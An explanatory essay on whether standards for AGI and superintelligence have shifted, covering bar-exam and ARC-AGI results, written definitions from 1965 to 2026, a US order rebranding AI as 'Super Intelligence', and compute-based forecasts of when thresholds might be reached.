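In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass to practise. GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10%. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, later argued that GPT-4's ranking was too high because it appeared to be based on people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. Compared with people who sat it in July, GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on the essays, though its score was still high enough to pass.

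Bar examiners use their exam to license lawyers and had never proposed it as a test of machine intelligence. Candidates have usually spent three years at law school and can be expected to talk to clients, remember a case from one week to the next and notice when a problem is beyond their ability. The exam doesn't check for these abilities because most candidates have them. When OpenAI announced GPT-4's results, it didn't claim that passing the exam showed general intelligence, and it said the model was less capable than humans in many real-world situations.

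The bar exam therefore does not meet the first condition for moving the goalposts. Someone who told friends in 2015 that a machine able to pass the bar would be as intelligent as a lawyer, and denied it in 2023, may have moved their own goalposts, but there is no record of a prominent proponent doing this, as there is for chess.

Much newer models still do far better on exams than in jobs, including those that fell short of Epoch AI's employee standard in November 2026. The exams given to people are a poor proxy for the ability to do a job, for the same reason that chess is. The remedy is to test the missing abilities directly, because harder exam questions would only produce another poor measure of whether a system can do the job.

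### The ARC-AGI series

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzles that tests whether a system can learn new rules from very little experience. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, introduced it in 2019 and defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. He argued that a system that solved the puzzles as well as people could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that now runs the series, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

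| Version | Released | Main abilities tested | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Inferring a rule from a few examples | About 5% | About 80% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Interpreting symbols, combining rules | 24% (best entry in a 2025 competition) | Close to human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals, planning | 0.43% (GPT-5.5), 0.18% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

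*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the ARC-AGI-2 competition. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to discover both the goal and the rules. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* is the source for the early ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test and determines what information the model can retain between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations.

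OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that turning on similar features greatly improved the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra's scores also depended heavily on memory. With the developer's features, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, including none, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness.

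The adapter score could be the fairer comparison with humans, because people don't have to rely on written notes to remember their last move. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, where deciding what to remember is part of the task, and on that view Astra hasn't passed yet.

OpenAI used Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 to declare the "AGI era", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It added that it had said clearly when it launched the test that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. If so, ARC Prize didn't raise its standard after Astra's result, because it had never presented the test as sufficient proof of AGI.

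ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Someone determined to deny that machines are intelligent would have had little reason to publicise this.

The philosophy blogger gus1365199, in *Summits and Goalposts*, uses an idea from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos to separate fair replacements from unfair ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton's theory proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be and found Neptune. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe, by contrast, kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits, which fitted the old observations but predicted nothing new. On this view, replacing a test is fair if the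 critic says what machines still lack and builds a test to detect it, but unfair if the critic just insists that the latest success doesn't count.

The blogger compares the ARC-AGI series to the search for Neptune. The comparison is fair to ARC Prize's methods, but finding a gap is less impressive when the designer already knows what current models are bad at. Each version exposed a real weakness, but models have overcome each one faster than the last. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about one, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months if we accept the adapter score.

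Replacing ARC-AGI-1 is the hardest case to defend. Chollet had said in 2019 what solving it would show, but when o3 reached human level on it, he wrote that passing didn't amount to AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. Either o3 had much of the broad learning ability he had described, or the puzzles measured that ability less well than he had thought. The second seems more likely, given the tasks o3 failed.

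The next version could better test whether ARC Prize is consistent. In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, though most people can't do either. ARC Prize will have raised the 2024 standard if it can no longer find easy tasks that machines fail, but withholds the term AGI because they fail tasks that most people fail too. It could reply that AGI means acquiring any skill that some human has, but that standard is harder to meet than the one Chollet described.

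### Whether the standard for AGI has gone up or down

Béchard builds his case on a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. The history of the term AGI also shows the standard rising. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's chess victory, and it later caught on as a name for a system that could work across many fields, since beating everyone at one game was no longer enough. Béchard thinks the higher demands are partly fair because machines still lack something, but he adds that human abilities are uneven too, and that we notice this less because we use ourselves as the standard.

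Someone in 1995 who saw a machine draft a will and translate speech would probably have assumed that it could do the rest of a lawyer's or an interpreter's job, because a person with those skills could. The friend may well be right about 1995, but people then would have been judging by the same kind of proxy that failed for chess.

An essayist writing online in late 2025 goes further, arguing that a system that could play chess and talk about the game would have counted as AGI in 2010, and that language models reached that level in about 2021. People in the industry now use "AGI" for a system that could replace AI researchers, which used to be called "seed AI". The essayist also believes that a weak form of superintelligence has arrived. Leading models had passed the human average on every IQ-style test in one collection and could solve about half the problems in the Putnam, a mathematics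 contest in which the median undergraduate often scores 0 or 1 out of 120.

The argument that the standard has been raised is weak for superintelligence. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom was already using the word for something much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, so being above average was never enough. The argument is stronger for AGI, but one reader remembered a different standard for it, a system that could learn to do any job a person can. If two people who followed the subject remember the term so differently, it may have been too vague to have a single standard that could be raised.

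In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI companies, argues that his standard for AGI hasn't moved and that others keep lowering theirs. In May 2023, he defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, approved the definition at the time. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also proposed concrete tests, including following the plot and the characters' motives in a film or novel, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

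Gary Marcus accuses others of making the definition of AGI easier to satisfy. OpenAI has described AGI as systems generally smarter than humans, but it has also defined it by economically valuable work and reportedly discussed a definition based on profits. Marcus objects to the work-based definition because a separate narrow program for each job could do all the work without any general intelligence. In October 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that AGI had in effect already arrived. Marcus replied that they had fitted the definition to what existing systems could do, although those systems still invented facts in biographies and made illegal chess moves.

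Béchard and Marcus can both be right because they are mostly describing different people. Béchard describes a public that is no longer impressed, while Marcus criticises companies and researchers who want to say that AGI is here or close. Toner's explanation fits the dispute over AGI best, because the term is vague enough that some people can choose a stricter meaning and others a looser one as systems get closer to it. She advises dropping the term and naming a specific milestone, such as AI that fully automates AI research or that can keep itself running without people.

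Marcus has partly done this. His definition leaves some room for argument, because he doesn't say how reliable a system must be or which humans it has to match, but his list of tests leaves much less. If one system passes all of them and he then asks for something harder before calling it AGI, he will have moved the goalposts.

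## How definitions of AGI and superintelligence have changed

People often misremember what they once expected of AI, so written definitions are better evidence of whether the standard has moved. The most important parts of a definition are which humans a machine has to match or beat, on which tasks, and what evidence would show that it has done so. Suppose a system outperforms the median adult on 90% of tasks and the best specialist on 20%. It easily meets a definition that requires median performance on most tasks, but falls far short of one that requires beating the best specialist on nearly all of them.

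### Definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on military technology introduced the term AGI and defined it. OpenAI included its own definition in its 2018 charter, a statement of principles. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a series of increasingly demanding standards. In December 2024, The Information reported that a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI contained a test for AGI based on profits. Later definitions appear in a 2025 Google announcement about AGI safety, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and in *From AGI to ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026) by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues.

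| Date | Source | Compared with | Tasks | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Gubrud | The human brain | Essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | Only by trying the system in many jobs |
| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Humans in general | Most economically valuable work | Only after agreeing how to count work |
| 2023 | *Levels of AGI*, second level | The median skilled adult | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | In principle, but the paper has no set of tests |
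| 2023 | Microsoft and OpenAI | Nobody | Anything that earns a profit | Partly, from OpenAI's accounts |
| April 2025 | Google | Humans in general | Most cognitive tasks | Only after agreeing on a list of tasks |
| October 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Yes, for the most part |
| June 2026 | Genewein and colleagues | The median human | A wide range of cognitive tasks | Only after agreeing on a list of tasks |

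OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. If office work made up 40% of hours but 55% of wages, a system that outperformed humans at all of it and nothing else would be AGI by wages but not by hours.

The charter's standard could also rise even if its wording stays the same. When machines take over a kind of work, its price tends to fall, and people move to work that machines can't do. If we measure economically valuable work again each year, the tasks that machines can do will count for less each time. Using a list of jobs fixed in 2018 would avoid this, but the charter doesn't contain one.

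Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with five levels.

| Level | Name | Performance required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | At least the median skilled adult |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

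"Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI" in 2023. A system's level depends on what it can do, so slow adoption by companies doesn't lower its rating. But two people could still disagree about a model's level, because they would have to choose the test tasks themselves.

Google DeepMind has since used different levels for different purposes. Its 2025 safety paper focused on systems at the 99th percentile, while i-SCOOP's *From AGI to ASI*, an article about the 2026 paper, describes that paper's starting point as a system as smart as a median human. Shane Legg co-wrote both *Levels of AGI* and the 2026 paper. The 2025 paper was about which systems to prepare for, and *Levels of AGI* already included both levels, so the change from the 99th percentile to the median doesn't show that the standard was lowered.

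In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any one model, rather than as a single model. Agüera y Arcas had argued in 2023 that AGI was in effect already here, so "may arrive" sounds like a higher standard. But the wording may just reflect how most readers now use the term, or his co-authors' views.

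### The Microsoft contract

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft's licence covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when OpenAI had reached it. The definition of AGI was therefore worth a lot of money to both companies.

According to The Information, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. When the report appeared, OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and didn't expect a profit until 2029.

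Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, though it is easy to count. Apple makes roughly $100 billion a year in profit, mostly by selling phones. A company could also build a system as capable as any human and earn little from it, because rivals had one too or it cost too much to run. And since the test reportedly concerned the ability to earn the money, OpenAI could have claimed to pass it before making any profit.

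The companies announced new terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and less would depend on the panel's answer:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
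- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

The announcement didn't include the definition that the panel would apply. It made the judge more independent without making the standard any clearer.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to make AGI measurable. They define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed that theory by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well or badly on. Each ability is worth 10 points, and the tests resemble those psychologists give people.

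| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall but gained none for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it for later. A model with full marks on everything else would score 90% but function like a person with amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps, for example by having a model reread an enormous amount of text instead of remembering it.

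The equal weights and the list of abilities are both choices. Psychologists found these abilities by studying how people differ, so the method can miss an ability that nearly everyone has. The list might therefore omit abilities that matter a great deal for a machine, such as staying focused on one goal for a month or noticing that an instruction makes no sense. Even so, this is the easiest of the seven definitions to argue about productively, because a critic can dispute a particular score.

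Gary Marcus is one of the paper's many co-authors, so if he denies that a system scoring 100% is AGI, he will be contradicting a definition he helped write.

### Definitions of superintelligence

I. J. Good gave the earliest well-known definition of superintelligence in 1965, calling it an "ultraintelligent machine". Nick Bostrom defined it in 1997 and again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. OpenAI's leaders described it in a May 2023 post about governing it, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defined it in July 2025. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, used its own definition in a public statement calling for a ban. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the DeepMind Institute, gives the most recent definition.

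| Date | Source | Compared with | Tasks | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | "Any man however clever" | All intellectual activities | By contests with the leading people in each field |
| 1997 | Bostrom | The best human brains | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | Only in fields with agreed measures |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Humans in general | Virtually all domains of interest | Only after deciding which humans and domains count |
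| May 2023 | OpenAI | Experts, and one of the largest corporations | Most domains, and total productive activity | Partly, by measuring output |
| November 2023 | *Levels of AGI*, fifth level | All humans | A wide range of non-physical tasks | In principle, but the paper has no set of tests |
| July 2025 | Zuckerberg | Human intelligence | "Every way" | No |
| October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Only after agreeing on a list of tasks |
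| November 2026 | Genewein | Large groups of experts | Nearly all domains of interest, including research that takes years | Yes, but slowly and at great cost |

The range of tasks covered by the definitions has changed little since 1965, except that OpenAI's covers only most domains. The margin by which a machine must outperform people has varied more. Good's machine had to "far surpass" people and Bostrom's had to be much smarter than them or greatly exceed them, while Zuckerberg's only has to surpass human intelligence.

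A bigger difference is whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together. A machine could outperform every individual without outperforming the whole group. The distinction hardly matters in chess, where Kasparov won a 1999 internet match against more than 50,000 people who chose their moves by vote. It matters a great deal for work such as designing and building the rockets that took people to the Moon, which no single person could have done. Elon Musk has spoken of AI smarter than all humans combined, but he hasn't explained how to add people's intelligence together.

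Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, a Romanian news report on Genewein's essay, describes his ASI as a system that consistently beats teams of specialists. This is a higher standard than Good's. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl argues that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligences because they have capabilities that no individual has. Weyl has a point if a system only has to outperform one person and an organisation counts as a single system. Genewein's standard avoids this problem by comparing the machine with organisations.

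Genewein's comparison with groups has a precedent in Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes a "collective superintelligence" made of many smaller minds. Such a system has to vastly outperform any existing cognitive system, including organisations.

His standard would be very expensive to check. If the comparison needed 1,000 experts for three years, at $200,000 each per year, one trial would cost $600 million, and critics could still complain that the experts were badly organised. A cheaper method is to give a system problems that large organisations have already failed to solve, but this works best in fields such as mathematics, where people can verify the answer.

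None of these definitions includes a price. According to Mediafax, the essay describes a hypothetical task that today's systems could do with $1 billion of computing but that might cost about $1,000 in ten years if hardware and software keep improving at the assumed rate. The cost would fall by a factor of a million, or about four each year. A laboratory could reasonably claim to have built superintelligence when the task cost $1 billion, while an employer could reasonably disagree until it cost $1,000.

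The essay also includes an estimate that the world's effective stock of computing power for AI could grow about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. If the standard is a large group of experts, developers could try to meet it by running more copies of a system. Mediafax reports that more and faster agents alone wouldn't guarantee ASI, because large groups are harder to coordinate and can spread false information among themselves.

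In Genewein's account, intelligence lies on a continuum, so the date of any single threshold matters less. In the abstract of the earlier paper, Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may cause a series of transformative changes rather than one big step when it reaches human level. They also deny, in a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, that ASI would be omnipotent or certain to cure ageing. The newsletter's author thinks the choice of examples hints that they consider such feats possible.

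### Whether the bar for superintelligence has moved

Between 1965 and 2025, the written standard changed little. Most definitions required a machine to outperform people at nearly everything, and they differed mainly in how large the margin had to be. Genewein then raised the standard, or at least made central a comparison that Bostrom had made only for one type of superintelligence. This isn't moving the goalposts, because no system had met the older definitions and different people wrote the new one.

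Everyday use of "superintelligence" has become looser. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was turning towards "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", which implies that other senses were in use. Meta named a division Superintelligence Labs that summer. In November 2025, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a "humanist superintelligence" effort that favoured systems for particular domains, such as medicine. A system that outperformed every doctor at medicine but could do nothing else would not meet any of the definitions in the table.

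Glenn Lockwood, who works on supercomputers, notes that people sometimes use "superintelligence" and "AGI" interchangeably, and that Anthropic talks about "powerful AI" instead. He says superintelligence, like the Turing test, is easy to define but hard to assess. Journalists usually use the word in its strict sense. For instance, 404 Media's *Google DeepMind is hiring a post AGI research scientist* describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as smarter than the smartest human in all domains.

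Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes a November 2026 post in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". The article adds that nobody has agreed on a technical threshold. This makes Wang's claim hard to refute, because he can choose the threshold later.

### Whether today's systems meet an older definition

Some older definitions of AGI are so modest that current systems clearly meet them. *Levels of AGI* itself rates current systems as meeting its first level. They also meet Altman's definition, "at human level, in many fields", if success at human exams counts as human level and a reasonable number of fields counts as many.

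The second level is harder to judge. The best models beat the median skilled adult on many written tasks, but the definition also covers learning new skills, and a model that forgets each conversation learns a job much less well than a new employee does. Google's wording is open to a similar dispute. Today's systems are probably at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks if every exam question counts as a task, but probably not if a task means a month of someone's work.

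Today's systems don't meet Gubrud's definition or the one in OpenAI's charter. Both require a system to do real work across most of the economy or the armed forces, and leading models haven't met even Epoch AI's employee standard. OpenAI's declaration of an "AGI era" doesn't show that any system meets the charter's condition.

No system meets Good's or Bostrom's definition of superintelligence either. Chess programs have been far better than any human for years, and *Levels of AGI* classed some of them as superhuman, but only as narrow systems. General models don't qualify because their abilities are still too uneven.

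### The American order to say "Super Intelligence"

The US government, by contrast, has moved to apply the term to AI in general. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the country should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed Executive Order 14434, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

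The Hindustan Times printed the full text of the order in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, but they don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms in any applicable setting.

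The order's stated reason for the new term is that today's best systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use. For now, though, the new term covers exactly the same systems as the old one, because the order adopts the definition of AI in an existing federal law. Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, summarises that definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. An email spam filter meets this definition. Unlike Good's definition, which required a machine to surpass the cleverest person alive at everything, it doesn't require a machine to outperform people at all.

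The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term that reflects the capabilities listed in the order's opening section, such as amplifying human ingenuity and unlocking new forms of creativity. These capabilities involve no comparison with human performance, so he has little to base a test on. He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the legal definition of AI. If he proposes a narrower definition, officials will need a name for the ordinary systems it leaves out, and they may no longer call them AI.

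The deadline was 28 November. No news outlet appears to have reported that Kratsios submitted a draft. He may have met the deadline anyway, because the order requires him to send the text to the president but not to publish it. Only Congress could then make it law.

Trump has also tried to get people outside the government to use the new name. On 8 October he said that the White House would regard people who use the old term, "artificial intelligence", as its enemies, according to Vedomosti's *Трамп поручил сделать термин «сверхинтеллект» обязательным* (2026). On 27 October he criticised the Wall Street Journal for using the old term and promised that his administration would soon be "officially BANNING" it in relevant documents "and everything else". International Business Times UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) points out that the order applies only to the executive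 branch and that Trump gave no evidence that "virtually everyone else" was adopting the new name.

On 28 November, the day of the deadline, Trump attacked the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying "artificial intelligence". He announced that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would "soon be making that term mandatory". The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes several ways it could act:

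- It could define the term and tell companies that similar terms might mislead investors.
- Its staff could issue guidance, check company filings, and ask companies that keep the old term to explain why.
- It could write a binding rule, which would probably require a formal process and an analysis of the costs to companies.

Companies could argue in court that forcing them to use a term violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately gave details, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* reports that Trump set no timetable. The article also compares the campaign with his orders to rename the Gulf of Mexico and Lake Ontario.

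The main objection to the plan is that "super intelligence" already meant something else. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, described the plan as rebranding AI "with an existing term of art". Researchers need the word "superintelligence" to distinguish a possible future system from present ones. If an official now warns Congress about the risks of super intelligence, listeners can't tell whether the official means a chatbot or a machine that could outthink a whole laboratory.

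Wiley Rein warns that the order could cause federal terms to diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary AI standards, has already announced it is updating its communications.

### Who gains from a higher or lower bar

**Companies** can benefit from either a low or a high standard. A low standard for AGI lets a company announce success and attract customers. But OpenAI's charter promises that if another careful, well-intentioned project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help it. A high standard makes it less likely that OpenAI ever has to do so. A high standard for superintelligence gives a company a reason to keep raising money after it has announced AGI.

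Investors' interests depend on their contracts. Under the original agreement, Microsoft would have lost access to new technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so it benefited from a strict definition of AGI. OpenAI's other shareholders had reason to prefer a looser one, which would have freed the company from its obligations to Microsoft sooner. The $100 billion test protected Microsoft well, which may be why the companies accepted such an odd definition of intelligence.

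Investors mainly need terms like "super intelligence" to have a stable meaning. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. If the agency required every company with a spam filter to use the term, investors would find it harder to recognise such exaggeration.

Critics who doubt that AGI is near benefit from a demanding definition, because it takes longer to prove them wrong. For campaigners against superintelligence, the choice of definition is harder. The Future of Life Institute's statement calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely, and strong public support. A demanding definition would leave existing products alone and attract more supporters, but regulators might recognise superintelligence only after someone had built it. They could act sooner under a looser definition, but the ban would then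 cover systems that many people already use.

**Governments** may want good publicity, which seems to have motivated the American order. Hindustan Times reports that the order was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter controls on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A grander name might encourage pride in American technology, but it might also frighten people more. Musk, who leads the AI company SpaceXAI, corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, according to The Straits Times. A company that depends on government contracts has an obvious reason to switch to "SI" too.

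Governments that want to regulate AI need definitions they can check. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and it avoids the terms AGI and superintelligence. Training compute is a poor measure of what a model can do, but regulators can require developers to report it without first agreeing on a definition of intelligence.

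## How compute trends and definitions set forecast dates

A trend forecast divides the distance to a threshold by the yearly gain. GPT-6 Astra scores 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would score, so suppose one forecaster sets the bar at 197 and another at 212.

| Gain per year | Years to reach 197 | Years to reach 212 | Cost of the higher bar |
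|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 2 | 3 | 1 year |
| 10 points | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 years |
| 5 points | 6 | 9 | 3 years |
| None | Never | Never | No date for either |

At today's pace, the two forecasters' dates are a year apart. If the pace falls to a third of that, the same 15-point difference puts them three years apart, and if growth stops, neither forecaster has a date. Changing the definition therefore shifts the forecast date most when progress is slow.

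The index rises steadily because compute and methods have both been improving by a roughly constant factor each year. If methods instead stood still and the largest training run grew by the same amount each year, from one unit to two, then three, the first tenfold increase would take 9 years and the second another 90. Raising the standard by one tenfold increase would then move the forecast date from 9 years away to 99.

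### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on compute is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system, using the brain and evolution as guides. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, given cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets.

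Cotra's lowest anchor was the computation a brain does while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does about 10²⁴ in 30 years. Her highest anchor, about 10⁴¹, was the computation done by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. If training compute keeps growing by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, it will take 24 years to go from the lowest anchor to the highest. Cotra spread her probability across these two anchors and several in between. Her median date was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

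GPT-4 used an estimated 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor in Cotra's forecast, but it didn't cause a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra had given that anchor little weight, so this is only weak evidence against her forecast. It does show that the brain's computation only loosely constrains how much compute training needs.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) is a shorter calculation that relies heavily on Cotra's work. It has three main steps:

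- **Budget.** A project on the scale of the largest physics experiments might spend $1 billion on a training run, and one on the scale of the Apollo programme might spend $100 billion.
- **Price.** A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and might buy between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ within a few decades. The largest runs would then use between 10²⁸ and 10³⁴ FLOP.
- **Requirement.** One second of brain activity is worth roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10 FLOP per parameter, a model that matches it needs 10¹² to 10¹⁶ parameters, or about twice that if the developer trains it efficiently and not to the limit of its ability.

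The conclusion was that future runs had a reasonable chance of matching human abilities on all tasks except those hardest to train for. The calculation did not account for any improvement in methods over 20 to 50 years, and it used the 2020 scaling law, which the Chinchilla scaling law soon replaced.

The estimate's price assumption has held up well so far. If Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $500 million, a dollar bought 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, ten times as much as in 2020, which matches the faster of the two historical trends behind the estimate. Spending has grown much faster than the calculation implied. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, it would reach 10²⁸ FLOP, the bottom of the range, in about 2027.

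Cotra, who now works at METR, said in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine adds that even most people who worry about extreme risks think they are a few years away, not a few months.

### Money, power and chips

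Fivefold growth a year can't last long, because chips get cheaper much more slowly than training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. At that rate, spending has to rise 3.6-fold a year to keep up the trend. Starting from the estimates for Grok 4, this gives:

| Year | Compute for the largest run (FLOP) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $0.5 billion |
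| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | $6.5 billion |
| 2029 | 3 × 10²⁹ | $84 billion |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | $300 billion |
| 2031 | 8 × 10³⁰ | $1.1 trillion |

According to *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 1% of GDP a year for a few years. One percent of American GDP is now roughly $300 billion, and if the trend continues, a training run will cost that much in 2030. A company might spend more if it expected to earn the money back, but the following year's run would cost over a trillion dollars.

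Electricity may run short at about the same time. Suppose that chips and their cooling deliver 3 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, a plausible figure for hardware of Grok 4's generation. A run the size of Grok 4's, spread over 100 days, would draw about 200 megawatts. If energy efficiency also improves 1.4-fold a year, the 2030 run would draw nearly 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average American electricity use. Developers can spread a run over several sites or train for longer, but neither would keep the trend going for many more years.

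Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that available power would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, and that chip supply would allow about 9 × 10²⁹. The trend in training compute passes the power estimate in early 2029 and the chip estimate about a year later.

If spending then stopped growing and only the chips improved, compute would grow by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, about a fifth of the present rate. The effect on capability depends on what happens to algorithms. If algorithms now improve sixfold a year, compute accounts for about 7 of the 15 points the index gains each year, and algorithms for about 8. If algorithmic progress continued at that rate, the index would still rise by about 9 points a year. If it slowed as much as compute growth did, the index would rise by only 3 points a year, and raising the threshold by 15 points would delay the forecast date by nearly five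 years.

The truth is probably in between, because in Whitfill and colleagues' model, less compute also slows algorithmic progress. AI that does research could counteract that slowdown.

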